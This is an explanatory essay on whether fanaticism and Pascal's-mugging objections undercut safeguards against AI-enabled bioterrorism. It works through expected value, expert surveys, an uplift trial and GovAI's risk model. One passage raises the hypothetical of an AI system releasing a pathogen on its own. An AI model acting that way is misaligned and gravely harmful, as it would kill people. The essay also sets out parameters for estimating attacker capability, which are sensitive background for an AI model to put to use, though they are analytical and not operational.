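# Whether fanaticism objections apply at the probabilities claimed for AI-enabled bioterrorism

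## The fanaticism objection and the risk it is raised against

AI-enabled bioterrorism is the use of a pathogen or toxin as a weapon by people who rely on an AI system for some of the knowledge the attack requires. AI companies, researchers and legislators disagree about how much to spend, and how much to restrict, to prevent it. One objection to the proposed safeguards comes from decision theory, the study of how to choose under uncertainty. It holds that the case for safeguards multiplies a very small probability by an enormous loss, and that nobody should trust such reasoning here because it leads to absurd conclusions elsewhere. Philosophers call this kind of reasoning fanatical. Whether the objection applies depends on how small the probabilities are and on which probabilities are meant, because participants in the debate often quote one and argue about another.

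### Expected value and Pascal's mugging

The expected value of an option is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Suppose a health ministry can spend a fixed budget on either a treatment programme that will certainly save five people or a vaccine project that has a 2% chance of saving 1,000 people and otherwise saves nobody. If each life saved counts as one unit, the treatment programme has an expected value of 5, and the vaccine project has an expected value of 0.02 × 1,000 + 0.98 × 0 = 20. A ministry that maximises expected value funds the vaccine project even though it will probably fail, and few people would call that choice unreasonable.

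A two-in-a-million chance of saving ten million people also has an expected value of 20 lives. So does a chance of 2 in 10<sup>20</sup> of saving 10<sup>21</sup> people, if there could ever be so many. Because the rule compares gambles only by expected value, the ministry has to rank these equally, and all of them above saving five people for certain. Most people stop agreeing somewhere along this sequence as the probability falls, but the arithmetic doesn't identify where.

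Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007), who writes on AI, named the difficulty in *Pascal's Mugging*. A stranger demands five dollars and threatens, if refused, to use magic powers from outside our universe to kill 3^^^^3 people. The arrows denote repeated exponentiation, and even the far smaller number 3^^^3 is an exponential tower of 7,625,597,484,987 threes. Calling the threat improbable is not enough to dismiss it. On the theories of probability Yudkowsky had in mind, a hypothesis becomes less probable as its shortest description gets longer, but a very short description can specify a very large number. The stakes can therefore grow much faster than the probability falls. Yudkowsky presented the case as a problem he could not solve, and did not conclude that one should pay.

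Two years later the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal's mugging*, turned it into a dialogue with smaller numbers. The mugger has forgotten his gun, so he asks Pascal for his wallet now in return for a larger sum tomorrow. Pascal puts the chance that the mugger will keep such a promise at 1 in 1,000, so the mugger raises the offer to 2,000 times the contents of the wallet. Pascal answers that his confidence drops as well, since he doubts that the man has so much money, which is a sound answer to most extravagant promises. The mugger then claims to be a magician who can grant any finite number of happy days. Pascal puts the chance that he has such powers and will use them as promised at one in 10 quadrillion (10<sup>−16</sup>). The wallet is worth one happy day to Pascal, and the mugger promises 1,000 quadrillion (10<sup>18</sup>). The expected return is 10<sup>−16</sup> × 10<sup>18</sup>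 = 100 happy days in return for one, and Pascal, who accepts no limit on how good an outcome can be, hands over the wallet. Every quantity in the story is finite, so he cannot blame the mathematics of infinity, as critics of the original Pascal's wager about belief in God often do.

Fanaticism is the thesis that any probability, however small, can outweigh a sure thing if enough is at stake. Anyone who maximises expected value and sets no limit on the value of outcomes has accepted it. But one can approve of the 2% vaccine project without accepting fanaticism, so there can be a boundary below which probabilities are so small that expected-value reasoning about them is suspect. Probabilities below that boundary are called Pascalian, and writers disagree about where it lies. Lewis, in *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian*, thinks that 10<sup>−10</sup> reasonably counts as Pascalian and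 that 10<sup>−2</sup> definitely does not, and he proposes one in a million as a very conservative line at or above which the worry should not arise. *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* draws a similar contrast on the grounds that people reason tolerably well about chances of 1 in 100 or 1 in 10,000, but badly about 1 in a billion.

### The objection at full strength

The fanaticism objection is raised against the claim that AI systems could let more people carry out attacks that now need rare skills. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, told the US Senate in 2023 that within two to three years such systems could "greatly widen the range of actors" capable of a large biological attack. The essay *AI Biorisk* quotes his testimony and classes the danger as a speculative risk. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of the opinions of 272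 experts, described two routes to harm, in which non-experts might make weapons that already exist and experts might make new ones. *Why They Disagree* (2025), an analysis of opinions about AI risk, records one speaker's opposing view that language models add nothing meaningful to ordinary sources of information, that a real weapon takes practical expertise which AI cannot supply, and that even capable groups avoid weapons that could infect their own side. Anyone who holds this view disputes the facts and can reject the safeguards on ordinary grounds, without the fanaticism objection, which is meant to work even if the probability is above zero.

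The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, raise the objection against estimates of existential risk from AI in general (the risk of human extinction or comparably permanent ruin). They observe that some people assign extinction an unfathomably large negative value because it would prevent all the lives that might follow. Multiplied by any probability, however small, that value makes preventing extinction everyone's first priority at all times. They extend the point to catastrophes that humanity would survive. With billions of lives at stake, the expected harm from even a 1% risk would give governments reason to multiply their spending many times over and to consider stopping AI development.

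When the argument is applied to bioterrorism, the probability of a mass-casualty epidemic has to come from judgement and modelling, because no AI-enabled attack has yet caused one. The loss has no obvious upper limit, since an advocate of safeguards can always count the people who would never live as well as those who would die. A well-known calculation by Bostrom, which the philosopher David Thorstad criticises in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023), shows how large the resulting figures can be. If the Earth can support 10<sup>16</sup> future lives, then cutting the chance of extinction by one-millionth of one percentage point (10<sup>−8</sup>) is worth a hundred million lives in expectation. If a critic proved that the cut was a thousand times smaller, it would still be worth a hundred thousand lives. Almost any harm done by safeguards looks small beside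 such figures, including the harm of holding back medical research, and almost no evidence about bioterrorism could change the conclusion.

The argument does not need a mugger with magical powers either. In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* (Balfour 2021), a stranger in a pub who wants a pint appeals to plausible facts about humanity's long-term future and to realistic, though infinitesimal, chances that an everyday action will affect it. If the same reasoning can persuade someone to buy a stranger a drink, its support for a biosecurity budget is a weak reason to fund one.

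This objection is serious, but it combines two separate complaints. One is that a probability is too small to reason with, and the other is that too little evidence supports it. Narayanan and Kapoor make the second complaint about the 1% case, saying that no method supports the number. One per cent is not a tiny probability. A government that believed a dam above a city had a 1% chance of failing this year would face very high stakes but no philosophical puzzle. According to the Effective Altruism Forum's reference entry on *Pascal's mugging*, people sometimes misapply the term to any case with high stakes, regardless of its probability. The fanaticism objection proper depends on how small the probability is, which depends on what one is measuring.

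### Which probability?

**The attack and the safeguard.** The probability of an attack determines how worried a government should be, but the benefit of a safeguard is the number of percentage points by which it lowers that probability. If the chance of an attack is 1% a year and a safeguard would stop one attack in ten, it lowers the chance by 0.1 percentage points a year. Reports of such effects are easy to misread because, as Thorstad explains, "a 20% reduction" can mean a relative cut, from 10% to 8%, or an absolute one, from 30% to 10%. The two readings differ most for rare events. Thorstad reworks a model by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie in which $250 billion of spending lowers the risk of a biological catastrophe that ends humanity by 1% of its starting level. Their starting estimates run from 2 in 100 per century down to 1.6 in a million, so the absolute reduction runs from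 2 in 10,000 down to 1.6 in 100 million. These two reductions lie on opposite sides of Lewis's line. A critic can therefore consistently grant that an attack is fairly likely and still call a particular safeguard a Pascalian bet.

If an event has probability r each year, independently of other years, the chance that it happens at least once in N years is 1 − (1 − r)<sup>N</sup>. The median expert in the survey *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* put the baseline risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths at 0.3% a year. This category includes accidents as well as terrorism. At that rate, the chance of at least one such epidemic in a century is 1 − 0.997<sup>100</sup>, or about 26%. Multiplying 0.3% by 100 gives 30%, which is too high because it counts a century with two epidemics twice. Conversely, a risk of 1% per century is about 1 in 10,000 per year.

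The 26% is the annual figure converted to a century, not a forecast. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports a survey about the single year 2028, and nobody should expect weapons, medicine and AI to stay the same for a hundred years after that. Still, the conversion shows a weakness in any rule that dismisses small probabilities without fixing a period. The same 0.3% a year is about 1 in 120,000 per day or 1 in 3 million per hour, although the risk itself is unchanged. Lewis makes the point with a pedestrian who does not look before crossing the road. He puts the risk of serious injury at roughly 8 in a million per crossing, which is easy to dismiss for a single crossing but would be foolish to ignore every day for a lifetime.

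Stating a risk over a long period can also mislead. Bostrom's one-millionth of a percentage point is a change in the risk accumulated over a billion years. Thorstad calculates that for humanity to have even that small a chance of lasting so long, the risk of extinction in each century would have to be on the order of one in a million. Many writers who worry about extinction put this century's risk at 15 to 20%, so a change that sounds negligible over a billion years would be an enormous achievement for any one century.

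**Baseline and conditional estimates.** A baseline estimate gives the current risk, while a conditional estimate gives the risk if AI systems reach a stated capability. In the same survey, the median rose from 0.3% to 1.5% a year on the condition that language models gained several capabilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. Quoting 1.5% alone as the risk assumes that the condition holds. Someone who gave it an even chance of holding, and kept to 0.3% otherwise, would estimate the risk at 0.5 × 1.5% + 0.5 × 0.3% = 0.9% a year. Because the baseline epidemics might happen without AI, one could attribute to AI only the increase of 1.2 percentage points when the condition holds. A safeguard aimed only at AI could remove at most that increase.

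**Limited-casualty and extinction-level attacks.** An attack could kill thousands to millions of people without ending humanity, or it could cause human extinction. The probabilities of these outcomes differ, sometimes hugely. *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* summarises a 2022 forecasting tournament in which superforecasters (generalists who have scored well on short-range questions) gave a median probability of 0.8% for a catastrophe from an engineered pathogen and 0.01% for extinction from one. Biorisk experts gave 3% and 1%.

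The stakes also differ in kind. The losses from a limited-casualty attack have a ceiling, which limits the expected death toll. A 0.3% annual chance of 100,000 deaths comes to 300 expected deaths a year. A model in GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, which assumes that AI gives more people the necessary skills, yields about 12,000 additional expected deaths a year. Figures like these can justify a good deal of spending, but a health ministry can compare them with other causes of death and decide that some safeguards cost too much. Justifying safeguards at any cost requires counting the 10<sup>16</sup> future lives, and therefore depends on the probability of extinction, the estimate on which the superforecasters and the experts disagree most.

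A reader who accepts 0.3% a year for a large human-caused epidemic, and assumes for the sake of illustration a measure that would prevent one in ten, can state that single belief in all of these ways:

| Quantity | Probability or reduction | As odds |
|---|---|---|
| At least one epidemic in a century | 26% | about 1 in 4 |
| An epidemic in a given year | 0.3% | about 1 in 330 |
| Reduction per year from the measure | 0.03 percentage points | about 1 in 3,300 |
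| An epidemic on a given day | 0.0008% | about 1 in 120,000 |
| Reduction per year from one person who contributes a thousandth of the measure | 0.00003 percentage points | about 1 in 3.3 million |

The first and last rows differ by a factor of almost a million, and estimates for extinction would start lower and vary at least as much. Which of these quantities, if any, lies in the Pascalian range?

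## What experts and forecasters say the probability is

Many of the published probabilities come from expert elicitation. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a paper from a technical workshop, uses that term for formal methods of extracting expert judgements and combining them into probabilities. The surveys cover different events over different periods, so several figures that seem to conflict are estimates of different things.

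### The 2025 survey of biosecurity experts

The figures of 0.3% and 1.5% a year come from the survey closest to the subject. Between December 2024 and February 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make and combine forecasts, surveyed 46 experts and 22 superforecasters. The experts included faculty from leading molecular biology laboratories and researchers from biosecurity think tanks. Most of the 46 held a doctorate, and 27 reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology. Respondents estimated the risk of a large human-caused epidemic in 2028, first as things stood and then assuming that AI systems had achieved certain results by early 2026.

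The rise to 1.5% was for a scenario in which a language model matches the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a troubleshooting test. Respondents considered thirteen scenarios, and some of the others raised the estimated risk by a similar amount. The Institute's summary describes the superforecasters' results as similar but gives neither separate medians nor the spread of individual answers. Its chart shows a 95% confidence interval for the median, which indicates how far the median might move with a different sample of experts. That interval can be narrow even when the experts in the sample disagree widely.

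The median expert put the risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to synthesise living influenza virus, and at 0.4% if safeguards were also in place. The 1.25% is slightly lower than the estimate for a top score on the test, even though giving half of non-experts a practical skill sounds far more dangerous. The experts may have taken a top score as a sign that AI would also help with much else. Or they may have found the scenarios too remote to rank precisely, in which case the fivefold rise is better evidence that the risk would increase than of how much it would increase.

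AI has since met at least one of the conditions. Most participants expected AI to match the best virology team only after 2030. By April 2025 the Institute and SecureBio, a non-profit that works on pandemic preparedness, had found that OpenAI's model o3 already did. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* reports that o3 outperformed 94% of expert virologists on the test. The Institute thinks AI has probably also met a second condition, strong performance on long written questions about creating biological threats.

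The experts may not now put the risk at 1.5%, because a conditional forecast records what people expect to believe after learning a fact, and they may react differently when they actually learn it. The nearest thing to a check is a later survey by the same institute, taken some months after o3's result, in which the median was again 0.3%. But its respondents were mostly or entirely different people, and they may not have known about o3 or thought it mattered.

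### The Active Site trial

The later survey accompanied a laboratory experiment. Active Site, a non-profit that evaluates AI in biology, gave 153 novices eight weeks to attempt laboratory tasks like those involved in reconstructing a virus. They had all the materials but minimal instruction. Active Site randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet and language models. Some of the models ran without their biosecurity safeguards.

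In the group with language models, 5.2% completed all three core tasks, compared with 6.6% in the group without them. If the groups were about equal in size, that is four people compared with five, and the difference is not statistically significant. The result makes a large benefit from the models seem unlikely, but a trial with so few successes could easily miss a modest one. The trial also used models from mid-2025, which newer ones have since replaced. According to Transformer, OpenAI described GPT-5.2 in December 2025 as "on the cusp" of helping novices cause severe biological harm.

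In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues report the predictions of 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. The median respondent expected 12% of the novices to succeed without language models and 27% to succeed with them. Superforecasters were closest to the actual results, at 8% and 16%. The virologists, who know the work best, were furthest off at 30% and 40%, perhaps because they underestimated how hard the work is for someone who has never done it. The groups were small and the differences between them were not statistically significant, although the same ranking appeared in more than three-quarters of resamples of the data.

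The same people estimated the chance that in 2028 humans would cause an outbreak that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion of damage. Their median was 0.3%, but a quarter of them gave 0.005% (1 in 20,000) or less and a quarter gave 1% or more, so the middle half of the answers spans a factor of 200. The 15 respondents who predicted the trial most accurately had a median of 0.18%, only modestly lower than the group's.

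Three months later, 65 of the 77 answered again, knowing one another's forecasts and the result of the trial. The models had helped far less than most respondents had predicted. Twenty-six lowered their estimate of the probability of an outbreak, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, and the range of answers narrowed considerably. Among the 15 most accurate, the median fell from 0.18% to 0.10%.

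Answers to a hypothetical question help to explain why the estimate did not fall further. Respondents imagined a repeat of the trial in which 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without it. Their median estimate of an outbreak rose to 0.7%, so a fivefold gain in novices' success rate roughly doubled the estimated risk. At a 50% success rate, the estimate reached 1.3%. The outbreak could also start with a laboratory accident or a government programme, which novices' skills do not affect. Suppose, for illustration, that novices account for 0.1 of the original 0.3 percentage points. Multiplying their part by five gives 0.2% + 0.5% = 0.7%, matching the survey. On that assumption, most of the 0.3% baseline comes from sources other than novices, and critics who quote it as a forecast of bioterrorism by newly capable amateurs overstate that risk.

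### Mass death and extinction

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) from June to October 2022, before the release of ChatGPT. Its 169 participants included 89 superforecasters and 14 biorisk experts. *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* reports that the median superforecaster expected 0.038 biological attacks by non-state actors with more than 100,000 deaths by 2050, and 0.15 by states. The median biorisk expert expected none of either kind. The superforecasters' figure for non-state attacks works out to a chance of about 0.14% a year over 28 years, close to the 0.15% baseline in GovAI's model of lone attackers.

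The experts were more worried than the superforecasters about larger disasters. The experts' median probability that an engineered pathogen would kill more than 1% of humanity within some five-year period this century was 10.25%, and the superforecasters' was 4%. The medians already given for a catastrophe (3% and 0.8%) refer to the deaths of at least 10% of humanity, and those for extinction (1% and 0.01%) to fewer than 5,000 survivors. The experts' median is less than three times the superforecasters' at the 1% threshold, about four times for a catastrophe, and a hundred times for extinction. General pessimism among the experts cannot fully explain this gap, because they gave catastrophes from natural pathogens a slightly lower probability than the superforecasters did (0.85% against 1%).

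The experts' answers are also hard to reconcile with one another. People who give a 1% chance of extinction from an engineered pathogen would normally give some chance of a large attack by 2050. The Institute suggests that the experts may not have connected their overall estimates with their estimates for particular routes, or that they were thinking of routes the questions didn't cover, such as an AI system releasing a pathogen on its own.

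The 1% figure has little evidence behind it. Only seven biorisk experts answered the final survey, compared with 73 superforecasters. Nobody gave reasons for the forecasts of catastrophe and extinction, because the organisers feared that written arguments about engineered pathogens could be dangerous. Outsiders therefore cannot examine the reasoning behind a hundredfold disagreement. The organisers also recruited partly through groups concerned with existential risk. Bridget Williams, who co-wrote the summary with the Institute, warns that the experts are not a representative sample of their field. Replying to a reader, the organisers said the experts were probably more worried than attendees at an ordinary health-security conference.

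*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) treats the tournament as the "gold standard" for forecasts of biological catastrophe, but acknowledges that the forecasts may not be correct, given the disagreement between the two groups. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and experts had been about equally accurate on 38 questions resolved by mid-2025. Superforecasters predicted the results of the Active Site trial more accurately, which is a slight reason to trust them more, but predicting how novices will perform over eight weeks is very different from predicting extinction by 2100.

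Earlier estimates do not narrow the range. In a survey Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom conducted at a 2008 conference, the estimated chance of extinction through disease by 2100 was 2.05%. In 2015, Dennis Pamlin and Stuart Armstrong put the chance of an "infinite impact" by 2115 at 0.01%. In 2020, Toby Ord estimated a 3.3% chance of existential catastrophe from pandemics by 2120, a broader category than extinction because it includes permanent ruin that leaves survivors.

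Newer forecasts take AI progress into account but do not separate out biological risks. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a panel survey from May and June 2026, the median expert gave a 2% chance that an AI-related catastrophe would kill more than 10% of humanity by 2100 if AI progressed slowly up to 2030, and a 10% chance if it progressed rapidly. The chances of such a catastrophe by 2030 were 0.08% and 1%, respectively. An engineered pandemic could cause such a catastrophe, but the survey does not show how much of the probability comes from engineered pandemics.

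### The 12% figure

In 2026, an Axios *Behind the Curtain* article about AI leaders' fear of a killer pathogen reported a much higher number, a 12% chance by 2030 of a catastrophe from "AI-enabled weapons and mass-harm capabilities", even with efforts to reduce the risk. The number comes from *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, an expert study by MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland. The study used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's reasons and then revise their answers over several rounds. The panel put the chance at 21% if no additional measures were taken against AI risks, with a 95% confidence interval from 15.1% to 27.5%.

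Both figures cover a category called "weapons and cyberattacks", which includes malicious software, autonomous weapons, and chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. An outcome counts as catastrophic if it kills more than a million people, costs more than $100 billion or does intangible damage on the scale of a civilisation, so a cyberattack that killed nobody could qualify. When the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 panel considered AI-driven events with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage, its members most often expected cyberattacks and errors in critical infrastructure, and ranked deliberate weaponisation of AI lower. A 2005 survey by the office of US senator Richard Lugar, which GovAI cites, also grouped different weapons together. The experts surveyed gave a 50% chance of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack within five years.

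The method may also have raised the numbers. The 12% is a mean, which a few very high answers can pull up, whereas the Forecasting Research Institute reports medians. Each expert divided 100% among five levels of severity, of which "catastrophic" was the highest. Even with mitigations, the panel gave all 24 risks in the study, including loss of privacy and overreliance on AI, at least a 5% chance of catastrophe by 2030. Either the experts think catastrophe is that likely from every one of these risks, or people who fill in such a scale are reluctant to assign almost nothing to the top level. The study describes its figures as summaries of belief, not calibrated frequencies. Quoting the 12% as the probability of an AI-enabled biological attack is a misreading.

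### The estimates side by side

The last column of the table converts each figure into a constant annual risk so that figures for different periods can be compared. A probability p over N years becomes an annual risk of 1 − (1 − p)<sup>1/N</sup>. For the tournament's expected numbers of attacks, the table divides by the number of years instead. The conversion assumes the risk is the same every year, so the comparison is only rough.

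| Source and respondents | Event | Deaths | Window | Probability | Annual equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2025: experts | Human-caused epidemic | Over 100,000 | 2028 | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| Same, if AI matches top virologists | Same | Over 100,000 | 2028 | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| Same, if half of non-experts can synthesise influenza | Same | Over 100,000 | 2028 | 1.25% | 1.25% |
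| Parry and colleagues: all groups, before and after the trial result | Human-caused outbreak | At least 100,000, or $1 trillion in damage | 2028 | 0.3%, then 0.2% | 0.3%, then 0.2% |
| Same, if 25% or 50% of novices succeed with AI | Same | Same | 2028 | 0.7% or 1.3% | 0.7% or 1.3% |
| 2022 tournament: superforecasters | Non-state biological attack | Over 100,000 | 2022–2050 | 0.038 attacks | 0.14% |
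| Same | State biological attack | Over 100,000 | 2022–2050 | 0.15 attacks | 0.54% |
| 2022 tournament: biorisk experts | Either kind of attack | Over 100,000 | 2022–2050 | 0 attacks | 0 |
| 2022 tournament: superforecasters; experts | Engineered pathogen | Over 1% of humanity | 2022–2100 | 4%; 10.25% | 0.05%; 0.14% |
| Same | Engineered pathogen | At least 10% of humanity | 2022–2100 | 0.8%; 3% | 0.01%; 0.04% |
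| Same | Engineered pathogen | Extinction | 2022–2100 | 0.01%; 1% | 0.00013%; 0.013% |
| 2008 conference survey | Disease | Extinction | 2008–2100 | 2.05% | 0.02% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026: experts, slow; rapid AI progress | AI-related catastrophe of any kind | Over 10% of humanity | 2026–2100 | 2%; 10% | 0.03%; 0.14% |
| *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*: with; without mitigations | AI-enabled weapons or cyberattacks | Over 1 million, or $100 billion in damage, or equivalent harm | 2025–2030 | 12%; 21% | 2.5%; 4.6% |

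Except for the experts' median of zero, every median estimate for an event short of extinction is at least 1 in 10,000 a year, a hundred times Lewis's proposed threshold of one in a million. The least worried quarter of respondents in the follow-up survey included estimates of 0.005% and lower, and 0.005% is still fifty times the threshold. The superforecasters' extinction estimate works out to about 1.3 in a million a year, just above the threshold, but to 1 in 10,000 over the whole century.

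### Forecasting what has never happened

These estimates may reveal little, because the event has no precedent. *Extinction of the human species*, a review of possible causes, says some risks are hard to estimate because they are so rare that they leave little evidence, are entirely new, or depend on several interacting trends. Large-scale AI-enabled bioterrorism has all three features. Steph Batalis of Georgetown University told Transformer that there have been fewer than a couple of dozen biological attacks of any size. The deadliest in modern US history, the anthrax letters of 2001, killed five people.

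Forecasters usually start with a base rate, the frequency of similar events in the past, and adjust it. In the 2022 tournament, they disagreed about which past events to count. Some wanted to include failed or suspected attacks, but most counted only attacks that would have met the question's definition, which gave a base rate of zero for large attacks. Multiplying zero by any adjustment for new technology still gives zero, so forecasters who start there have to rely entirely on judgement. Even if the annual risk of a biological attack with 100,000 deaths had been 1% since 1945, there would have been about a 45% chance of no such attack in the following eighty years, so the absence of past attacks is only limited evidence that the risk is low.

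It will take a long time to learn which of these forecasts are right. Suppose three people put the annual risk of a large epidemic at 0.03%, 0.3% and 3%. Their estimates imply that the chance of ten years without one is 99.7%, 97% and 74% respectively. A decade without a large epidemic would therefore count slightly against the third person and would hardly distinguish the other two, although their estimates differ by a factor of ten. Some participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* wanted to test replacing human panels with language models, but the models' forecasts would be just as hard to check. Groups of human experts also disagree too much on these questions to provide a firm baseline for judging the models.

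Researchers can check forecasts of the steps that might lead to an attack, and the respondents have made errors in both directions on these. They expected AI to take years longer than it did to match top virologists on a written test, but they also expected it to help novices in the laboratory much more than it did. These errors therefore don't justify simply lowering the respondents' estimates for alarmism or raising them for complacency.

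Surveys of experts and forecasters are much better evidence of what informed people believe than of the true frequency of epidemics. Those beliefs are still relevant to the fanaticism objection, because most of these respondents do not report tiny probabilities for attacks short of extinction.

Researchers will soon be able to check more of the steps. Respondents to the follow-up survey predicted that 7% of novices with AI would complete the core tasks if Active Site repeated its trial with 2026 models, and 11% if it did so in 2030. Several of the tournament's questions also resolve in 2030, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* proposes using them to test whether people who forecast well over five to eight years have different views about extinction from those who do not.

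## What quantitative risk models say the probability is

Someone who builds a quantitative risk model splits the event into steps, estimates each one and multiplies the estimates. Critics can then point to the step they think is wrong, which they can't do with a forecaster who gives 0.3% without showing where the number comes from. The estimates may still be guesses, and the final figure is no more reliable than they are.

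### The GovAI model

Luca Righetti of GovAI, an AI policy non-profit, built a model in 2025 of one kind of attack, in which an individual or a group of up to five people, acting without direction from a state or terrorist organisation, makes a contagious virus and starts an epidemic that kills more than 10,000 people within three years. The model leaves out states, larger groups, accidents and agents such as anthrax that do not cause epidemics, so Righetti suggests treating its results as a lower bound on the biological risk from AI. However, its threshold of 10,000 deaths is a tenth of the 100,000 used in the Forecasting Research Institute's surveys, so it also counts less severe epidemics.

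The model has six parameters. For the first, Righetti counts people with relevant education and enough money to equip a small laboratory. He scales US statistics on degrees and wealth up to the world and estimates that there are about 150,000 biologists whose doctorates involved laboratory work, 20 million graduates in science, technology, engineering or mathematics, and 200 million other people.

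He then estimates that, under good laboratory conditions, 20% of the biologists who seriously tried could make a known virus, compared with 1% of the science graduates and 0.05% of everyone else. He thinks that only a third of people willing to work on such a project for one month would continue for three months, and only 8% for a year. Most of the novices who succeed today would need at least six months, so an AI system would add much to the risk only if it made success possible for people who give up after three to six months.

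The third parameter is the share of those capable people who would also overcome practical obstacles outside the laboratory, such as obtaining materials and avoiding the police. Righetti estimates it at 65% for the biologists and 26% for the others. (Some of GovAI's summary tables mislabel it as the share who would be caught.) In one database of terrorist plots, 10 of the 48 individuals who sought a biological agent on their own obtained one. Righetti adjusts such figures upwards because people who can do the laboratory work are likely to be unusually able.

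The next factor is motivation, which Righetti defines as spending at least a month in a given year trying to turn a virus into a weapon. Nobody has direct data on how many people would do this, so he looked for comparable behaviour. Publicly listed attempts to assassinate US presidents come to roughly 0.1 per million Americans per year. Science graduates who sought biological weapons, and might have chosen a contagious one, come to about 0.01 per million. Many respondents to the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 survey gave far higher rates, but Righetti suspected that some had misread the question, and he treated those higher rates as an upper bound.

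The fifth parameter is the chance that an attack becomes an epidemic. He multiplies a 40% chance that any known virus would be suitable, a 50% chance that the attacker would choose such a virus and an 80% chance that it would then spread. The product is 16%, which he rounds to 20%. The sixth parameter is the death toll if an epidemic starts. He uses the history of natural epidemics to estimate an average of 2.5 million deaths, with a 90% interval from 100,000 to 10 million.

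| | Biologists with doctorates | Science graduates | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with the means | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Laboratory success | 20% | 1% | 0.05% |
| Practical success | 65% | 26% | 26% |
| Motivated in a given year | 0.3 per million | 0.03 per million | 0.01 per million |
| Product: chance of an attack per year | 0.59% | 0.16% | 0.03% |

The three products add up to about 0.77% a year, and a fifth of that is 0.15%. The biologists account for three-quarters of the total, although they are by far the smallest group. On these estimates, most of the current danger from lone attackers comes from people who do not need an AI system to teach them laboratory work.

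Righetti's published results come from a Monte Carlo simulation, which draws a random value for each parameter from its plausible range, multiplies the values and repeats this 100,000 times. The estimated annual probability of an epidemic is 0.15% (90% interval 0.02% to 1.4%), and expected deaths are about 2,000 a year (interval 146 to 35,000). Righetti describes this baseline risk as far below other public health priorities.

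Righetti's estimate is half the 0.3% in the 2025 survey. He suggests that the figures differ partly because the survey included laboratory accidents. He did not know the survey's figure when he made his estimate, but he had used the same respondents' answers to set several of his parameters, so the similarity between the two figures is weaker confirmation than it seems.

### The risk if AI passes two thresholds

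The conditional estimate assumes that AI systems have passed two tests. The first is to raise by 10 percentage points, in a three-month randomised trial, the share of science graduates who can make a virus as complex as influenza. The second is to help such graduates write attack plans that a panel of national-security judges rates as satisfactory. The first test is demanding, and the Active Site trial found no sign that mid-2025 models could pass it.

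If AI systems passed both tests and nobody added further safeguards, the annual probability of an epidemic in GovAI's model would be about 1.0% (90% interval 0.15% to 13%), and expected deaths would rise to 14,000 a year (interval 1,200 to 305,000). The number of people able to carry out an attack would grow elevenfold, from 89,000 to 981,000, but the probability would grow only sevenfold because most of the newly capable people belong to less motivated groups.

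To get this increase, Righetti raises laboratory success from 1% to 11% for science graduates, as the first test implies. He doubles it to 40% for biologists and raises it to 1% for everyone else. He leaves practical success unchanged, reasoning that help from AI would roughly cancel out the lower ability of the people it had brought in. He also doubles the motivation of both non-specialist groups, because people may be more willing to try something when they expect it to work.

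Multiplying these central values gives 1.1% a year, of which science graduates now account for about 60%. Without the doubling of motivation, the result is about 0.7%, so roughly two-fifths of the conditional risk depends on that assumption. The doubling is a reasonable guess about psychology, but no test of an AI system can check it.

Righetti also considers AI that helps attackers find more dangerous viruses. In that scenario the probability rises only a little further, to 1.3% a year, but expected deaths reach about 50,000 because the average epidemic kills four times as many people.

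All these figures come from the full PDF. The project's web page, also from GovAI, gives a rise from 0.1% to 0.6% a year and about 10,000 expected deaths.

### Why 1.0% of 2.5 million is not 14,000

The arithmetic doesn't seem to work. The unrounded probability is 1.05%, and 1.05% of 2.5 million is about 26,000 deaths a year, nearly twice GovAI's figure.

The discrepancy probably arises because the 2.5 million is a mean, while the 14,000 is a median, the middle result of the simulation. Righetti models the death toll with a lognormal distribution, which has a long tail of high values. If 90% of such a distribution lies between 100,000 and 10 million, its median is 1 million and its mean is about 2.7 million. Multiplying 1.05% by the median gives 10,500, much closer to the published 14,000.

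The difference between the median and the mean matters because expected value is a mean. Insurers, for example, can't base premiums on a household's median annual loss from fire, which is zero. If the simulated results are also roughly lognormal, the published intervals imply means about four times the medians, or around 8,000 deaths a year for the baseline and nearly 60,000 with AI. Even the figure of 26,000 would then be too low, because it combines a mean death toll with a median probability.

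These higher figures suit an expected-value calculation, but they depend on the largest epidemics, for which there is little evidence. When Righetti compared sources on the severity of epidemics, most gave an average of 1 million to 4.5 million deaths. Excluding epidemics with more than 100 million deaths cut that range to 0.4 million to 1.1 million. The median is therefore more robust, although it measures something slightly different from the expected value.

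### What the reviewers thought

Six subject-matter experts and five superforecasters reviewed a draft of the model in March and April 2025. They entered their own estimates for every parameter and could then depart from the results the model implied. Their combined median for the annual probability was 0.1% (90% interval 0.01% to 1%) as things stood and 0.6% (90% interval 0.1% to 3.3%) if AI passed both thresholds. The medians for expected deaths were 2,000 and 8,000, respectively.

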